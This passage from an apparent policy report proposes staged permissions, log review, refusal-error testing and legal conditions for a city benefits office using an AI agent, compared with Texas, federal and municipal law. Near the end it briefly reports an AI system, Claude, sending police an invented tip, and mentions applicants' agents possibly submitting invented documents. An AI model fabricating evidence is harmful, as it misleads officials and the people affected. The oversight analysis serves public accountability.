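| What forces a stop | Gaps in the log, or no log reader for 30 days | Too many mistakes in a monthly sample, or an action staff cannot undo | Too many wrongful refusals, an untested model update, or the end of a 12-month approval |

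Drafting is the least risky stage because staff check and send every letter. The agent may therefore start if the privacy officer does not respond, much as Berkeley's city manager may go ahead if the police board does not act. Rent relief files contain bank statements and sometimes medical letters, so the permission should cover applications in the current queue but not the archive.

The main danger at this stage is that busy caseworkers sign refusals after reading only the agent's summaries. The log can reveal some of this if it records whether the caseworker opened the applicant's documents. The condition could treat an office as using the agent for binding decisions, and require approval for that use, if its caseworkers sign more than one refusal in ten without opening the documents. A caseworker could still open a file without reading it, so whoever reviews the log would also have to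 check how long caseworkers spent on each file.

An action should count as reversible only if staff can undo it before the applicant loses anything. Many benefits offices close a claim if the applicant does not reply in time, so a mistaken request for a missing payslip could lead to a refusal that no one decided on. A caseworker should review any claim before it closes over an unanswered request from the agent. A claim that the agent has left unopened for a month should also go to a caseworker automatically. OMB's memo recognises that AI creates risks even when it "silently declines to take an action".

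At the decision stage, the office could ask for permission to let the agent approve claims but not refuse them. A wrongful approval costs the city money, but somebody wrongly refused may lose their home. If the fund refuses one claim in ten, an agent that could only approve might still finish up to nine in ten, so the office would get most of the time savings without the most dangerous permission. The split would also help in an emergency such as a flood, when the city manager could let the agent approve claims for seven days without a vote, but never refuse them.

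The outside reviewer determines whether the evidence meets the standard, and the council judges whether a machine should decide residents' claims at all. Either can refuse, and the council can't approve unless the reviewer finds that the standard is met.

The IT department would set an end date on every permission in the system itself, so that the agent automatically loses access if the council has not renewed its approval by then. This works only if the office can manage without the agent. An office that has let its caseworkers go cannot take back 1,000 claims a month, so the council would renew the approval whatever the evidence showed. The condition should therefore require named staff who can take over and who do the work without the agent for one week each year.

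### Testing refusals

An overall accuracy figure could hide serious harm. An agent that decided 12,000 claims a year and made 240 mistakes would be 98 per cent accurate. But if it refused 1,200 claims and all the mistakes were wrongful refusals, one refusal in five would be wrong. The limit should therefore apply to refusals alone.

Suppose the city wants to be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 2 per cent of refusals are wrong. If the true rate were 2 per cent, the chance of finding no mistakes among *n* refusals would be 0.98^*n*, which first falls below 5 per cent when *n* is 149. The office would therefore need to check 149 of the agent's refusals and find no mistakes. If it found three, it would need a sample of nearly 390 refusals. Since the agent refuses about one claim in ten, it would have to process about 1,500 past claims to produce 149 refusals. Running the agent is cheap,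 so most of the expense would be staff time for checking the refusals by hand.

The past decisions cannot be treated as the correct answers, because caseworkers make mistakes too. Two experienced caseworkers who had not seen the original outcome could decide each sampled claim again. Their results would also show how often the office wrongly refuses people, which is the fair rate to compare with the agent's. OMB asks federal agencies to compare AI with their existing processes in this way. It also advises them to make sure vendors have not trained their systems on the test data, so the city should keep its sample from the vendor.

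An appeal route needs to be tested as well as described. Staff from another department could file 20 mock appeals against refusals they know to be wrong, then record how many of the refusals a person reversed and how long that took. Once the agent is deciding claims, the share of appeals that succeed is a useful warning but a poor measure of error, because many people who are wrongly refused never appeal. Checking 25 randomly chosen refusals a month would give the reviewer a sample of 150 in six months, enough to test the 2 per cent limit again if none proved wrong.

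### The nearest existing law

The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1964*, in force since September 2025, comes closest to such a condition for AI in public services. It requires the state's Department of Information Resources to write minimum standards for "heightened scrutiny" AI systems, and requires state agencies and local governments to adopt them. The standards must require an assessment of a system's security risks, performance and transparency before deployment, and again whenever the system, the government data it uses or its intended purpose changes materially. Repeating the assessment after changes suits agents, whose models change often.

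The act's definition of a covered system is wider than the federal one in some ways and narrower in others. A system qualifies if its makers or users specifically intend it to make a decision about someone's access to a government service, or to be a "controlling factor" in one. A controlling factor includes anything that can alter the outcome, so an agent that chose which documents an official saw could count. But the act excludes systems intended for a narrow procedural task or a preparatory one. The benefits office could call its agent's summaries preparatory, and a general office agent may not be specifically intended for benefits decisions. A condition based on permissions avoids both arguments, because it depends only on whether the agent's account can close a claim.

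The Texas act is also weaker on who judges a system and on how it can be stopped. A state agency's vendor may carry out the required impact assessment, and the assessment is confidential, so an applicant cannot see the evidence for the system that refused them. The attorney general can ask a court to stop a violation, but a vendor that breaks the rules gets two consecutive 30-day periods to respond before a state agency may void the contract. In the example, the agent could decide about 2,000 claims in that time. A city should suspend the permission first and then give the vendor its 60 days.

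Of the 2026 laws, Atlanta's ordinance comes closest to a condition for agents in public agencies, because its top tier covers AI that ranks people. But it too depends on someone noticing when a general agent starts ranking people.

### The review load

A city that approved every change to its agents individually would need a large office. If each of the ten agents in the earlier example had four model updates and 12 permission changes a year, and two agents a year applied to move up a stage, the city would have to do 162 reviews a year.

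The only useful guide to how long each review might take is the San Francisco Controller's Office's figures. If the one employee assigned to that city's ordinance worked about 1,720 hours a year and did nothing else, each of the roughly 17 policies adopted in a year took about 100 hours. At that rate, 162 reviews would take 16,200 hours, a year's work for more than nine full-time reviewers.

The estimate may be too high, because checking a model update should be easier than writing a new policy. But it leaves out the time of departments, lawyers and elected officials. Even at 25 hours a review, the city would need more than two people.

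Matching the check to each agent's stage reduces the workload considerably. The table covers ten hypothetical agents, of which six only draft, three take reversible actions and one decides claims. The hours are guesses, except the 100 for a full review.

| Change | Number a year | Hours each | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any change to a drafting agent | 96 | 2 | 192 |
| Any change to an agent that takes reversible actions | 48 | 15 | 720 |
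| Permission change for the deciding agent | 12 | 15 | 180 |
| Model update for the deciding agent | 4 | 100 | 400 |
| Agent moving up a stage | 2 | 100 | 200 |
| Total | 162 | | 1,692 |

This comes to about one full-time reviewer. If the 15-hour checks took 40 hours, the city would need nearly two reviewers. If all ten agents decided claims, it would need more than three, even with the shorter checks. Most of the saving therefore comes from keeping most agents at the lower stages. San Jose's tiers save effort in a similar way.

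Someone still has to decide which updates matter. OMB defines a significant modification as one that changes the AI's impact enough to make earlier evaluations misleading. That is the right idea, but the office would have to make that judgment, and it wants to avoid a review. An automatic test would be harder to manipulate. After each update, the agent would rework the same 400 past claims, and if more than eight results changed, a full review would follow. Because an agent's answers can vary even without an update, the city should first run the old version twice to see how many results change.

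Rapid model change is the strongest objection to approving agents at all, because the version that passed the tests may disappear within months. The contract can require the vendor to keep the old version available for 60 days after releasing a new one, which leaves time to test. Urgent security fixes should not wait, so the city could install them at once and return the agent to drafting until it passes the test again. If updates came so often that the agent spent most of the year drafting, the product would not be stable enough to decide claims.

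### Which failures the clauses answer

Each of these clauses responds to something that has already gone wrong with a surveillance technology or a federal AI system.

| Clause | Failure it answers |
|---|---|
| Every permission expires, including those of agents already in use | San Francisco let 31 older technologies run for years without an approved policy |
| A named person outside the office reads the log each month | Outside agencies searched Mountain View's plate data about 600,000 times before anyone noticed |
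| New vendor features stay off until the IT department turns them on | Mountain View's statewide search had been on since installation |
| "Use" includes asking another person, agency or agent to do the task | Austin's police emailed photos to a suburb, and New Orleans police denied that sending a photo was a "use" |
| The office publishes error rates and appeal results | San Francisco's Fire Department reported only that it had used its drones "according to policy" |
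| A contract signed without the required evidence is void | Detroit posted its report late, and judges could not say what followed |
| A trial on real applicants counts as use | ICE relabelled a working licence plate tool as a pilot |

No wording could prevent some other failures. If a council declined to pay for the reviewer, the condition would switch the agent off unless members amended it, as San Diego's council did when it extended its deadline for old technology. Voters can also remove the condition altogether, as San Francisco's did for much of the police's equipment.

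A majority that wants the agent can also accept a weak test if the reviewer is equally lenient. Choosing the reviewer therefore matters as much as defining the test, and a city might let its elected auditor appoint the reviewer.

The hardest case is still an employee with proper access and a bad motive, as in the alleged tracking of an officer in San Diego. A caseworker could ask the agent for a former partner's new address and enter a real case number as the reason.

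The condition also cannot cover other people's agents. Applicants will use agents too, and one of those agents might send the office invented documents, much as Claude sent Philadelphia's police an invented tip.

### Small cities and split tasks

Small cities could not afford their own reviewer in this example, but most would not need one. On the figures above, a town with a single drafting agent would generate 16 changes a year, which would take 32 hours to check, so one shared reviewer could serve more than 50 such towns. Texas already allows similar sharing under S.B. 1964, which lets state agencies with 150 or fewer full-time employees jointly hire a data management officer.

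State certification could spread the cost further. Texas Policy Research reported an estimate that the act would cost the state about $7.28 million for 2026–27 and more than $4 million a year afterwards, and would require ten new staff. Texas has about 1,200 cities and 254 counties, so the annual cost is a little under $3,000 for each, roughly the price of one Flock camera. Those staff would write standards and train people, and inspecting products would add to the cost. A state could test each agent and model version once and leave each town to check its own permissions, logs and appeals, since a state laboratory can't tell whether a town's clerk answers appeals.

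Agencies may also try to divide the work so that no part looks serious. The benefits office could use one agent to summarise claims, another to recommend an outcome and a third to send the letters, and ask for drafting approval for the first two. The condition can address this by requiring the agency to keep the log by claim number and treating all the agents that handle a claim as one system. The stage then depends on the most serious thing that happens to the claim before a person opens the documents.

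Relabelling, which emptied parts of the federal high-impact category, would be harder because the condition doesn't depend on a risk label. An office could still misdescribe a permission. For example, a button called "update status" might close a claim, so the IT department should test each permission on a dummy claim before granting it.

Another objection is that this caution would make applicants wait longer. If every judge took the full time allowed, the agent would need about 14 months to reach the decision stage: 30 days for drafting approval, three months of logs, 60 days for the next approval, three more months of logs and then up to 150 days for the reviewer and council. Someone facing eviction may care more about getting a fast answer than about how well the agent was tested. A city with a long backlog could accept another city's logs and test results in place of some of its own,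 or let the agent move straight from drafting to approving claims. I would not shorten the process for letting the agent refuse claims, because caseworkers can handle 100 refusals a month without an agent.

### What state and federal law allow

Whether a city can write such a condition depends first on its state. The Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* overrides "any ordinance, resolution, rule, or other regulation" that a local government adopts on the use of AI systems. The clause doesn't specifically address a city's rules for its own staff. Its literal wording covers them, although under S.B. 1964 local governments are expected to adopt the state's standards for their own systems. Austin's council passed its surveillance chapter in April 2026, so it evidently thought cities still had some control, at least over surveillance equipment.

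A Texas city could defend the condition more easily if it put it in its contracts, because a customer that insists on separate logins and a right to suspend the product is choosing what to buy, not regulating AI. However, a contract gives residents no right to sue the city, and the city and the vendor can agree to change it. The Texas governance act doesn't give residents that right either, since only the attorney general can enforce most of it.

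Federal policy leaves states some room to set conditions on AI agents in their own agencies. President Trump's executive order of 11 December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), sought to limit state AI laws. It created a task force in the Justice Department to challenge them in court and told the Commerce Department to list the "onerous" ones. States on the list could lose some broadband funding, and agencies were to consider attaching similar conditions to other grants. The order also called for a bill to override conflicting state laws, but that bill was not to cover "State government procurement and use of AI".

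That exception covers only the proposed bill, and the order does not exempt laws on governments' own AI from the task force, the list or the funding conditions. The exception also mentions state governments but not cities, although a city could argue that it acts as part of the state. The practical risk for the benefits office seems low, because the order mainly targets laws that make AI models alter truthful outputs or force companies to disclose information. A state that wanted vendors' test results could reduce the risk by asking for them in purchasing contracts instead of demanding them from every AI company by statute.

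The recommendations the White House sent Congress in March 2026 would preserve rules on a state's own use of AI in procurement or public services, according to the National Governors Association's *In Summary*. A bipartisan draft bill in June would have overridden, for three years, state laws on developing AI models but not laws on using or deploying them, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

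The sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It would set a national standard for the largest AI developers, covering audits, incident reports and catastrophic risk, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). A press release carried by Capitol Releases said the sponsors had responded to seven weeks of feedback by writing a bill that would override less state law than the June draft. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed the bill as pending in a House committee.

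Congress had passed none of this by autumn. St. George (2026), in *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs*, reported in mid-September that no vote on AI regulation was expected soon. Two weeks later, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the November elections concerned electricity costs.

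None of these proposals would stop a city from limiting what its own agents may do, but they could affect what it knows about the models those agents run on. A document from one sponsor's office said the June draft would override a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. If a later bill revived that provision, a benefits office that wanted to know what data its agent was trained on would have to ask for that information in the contract.
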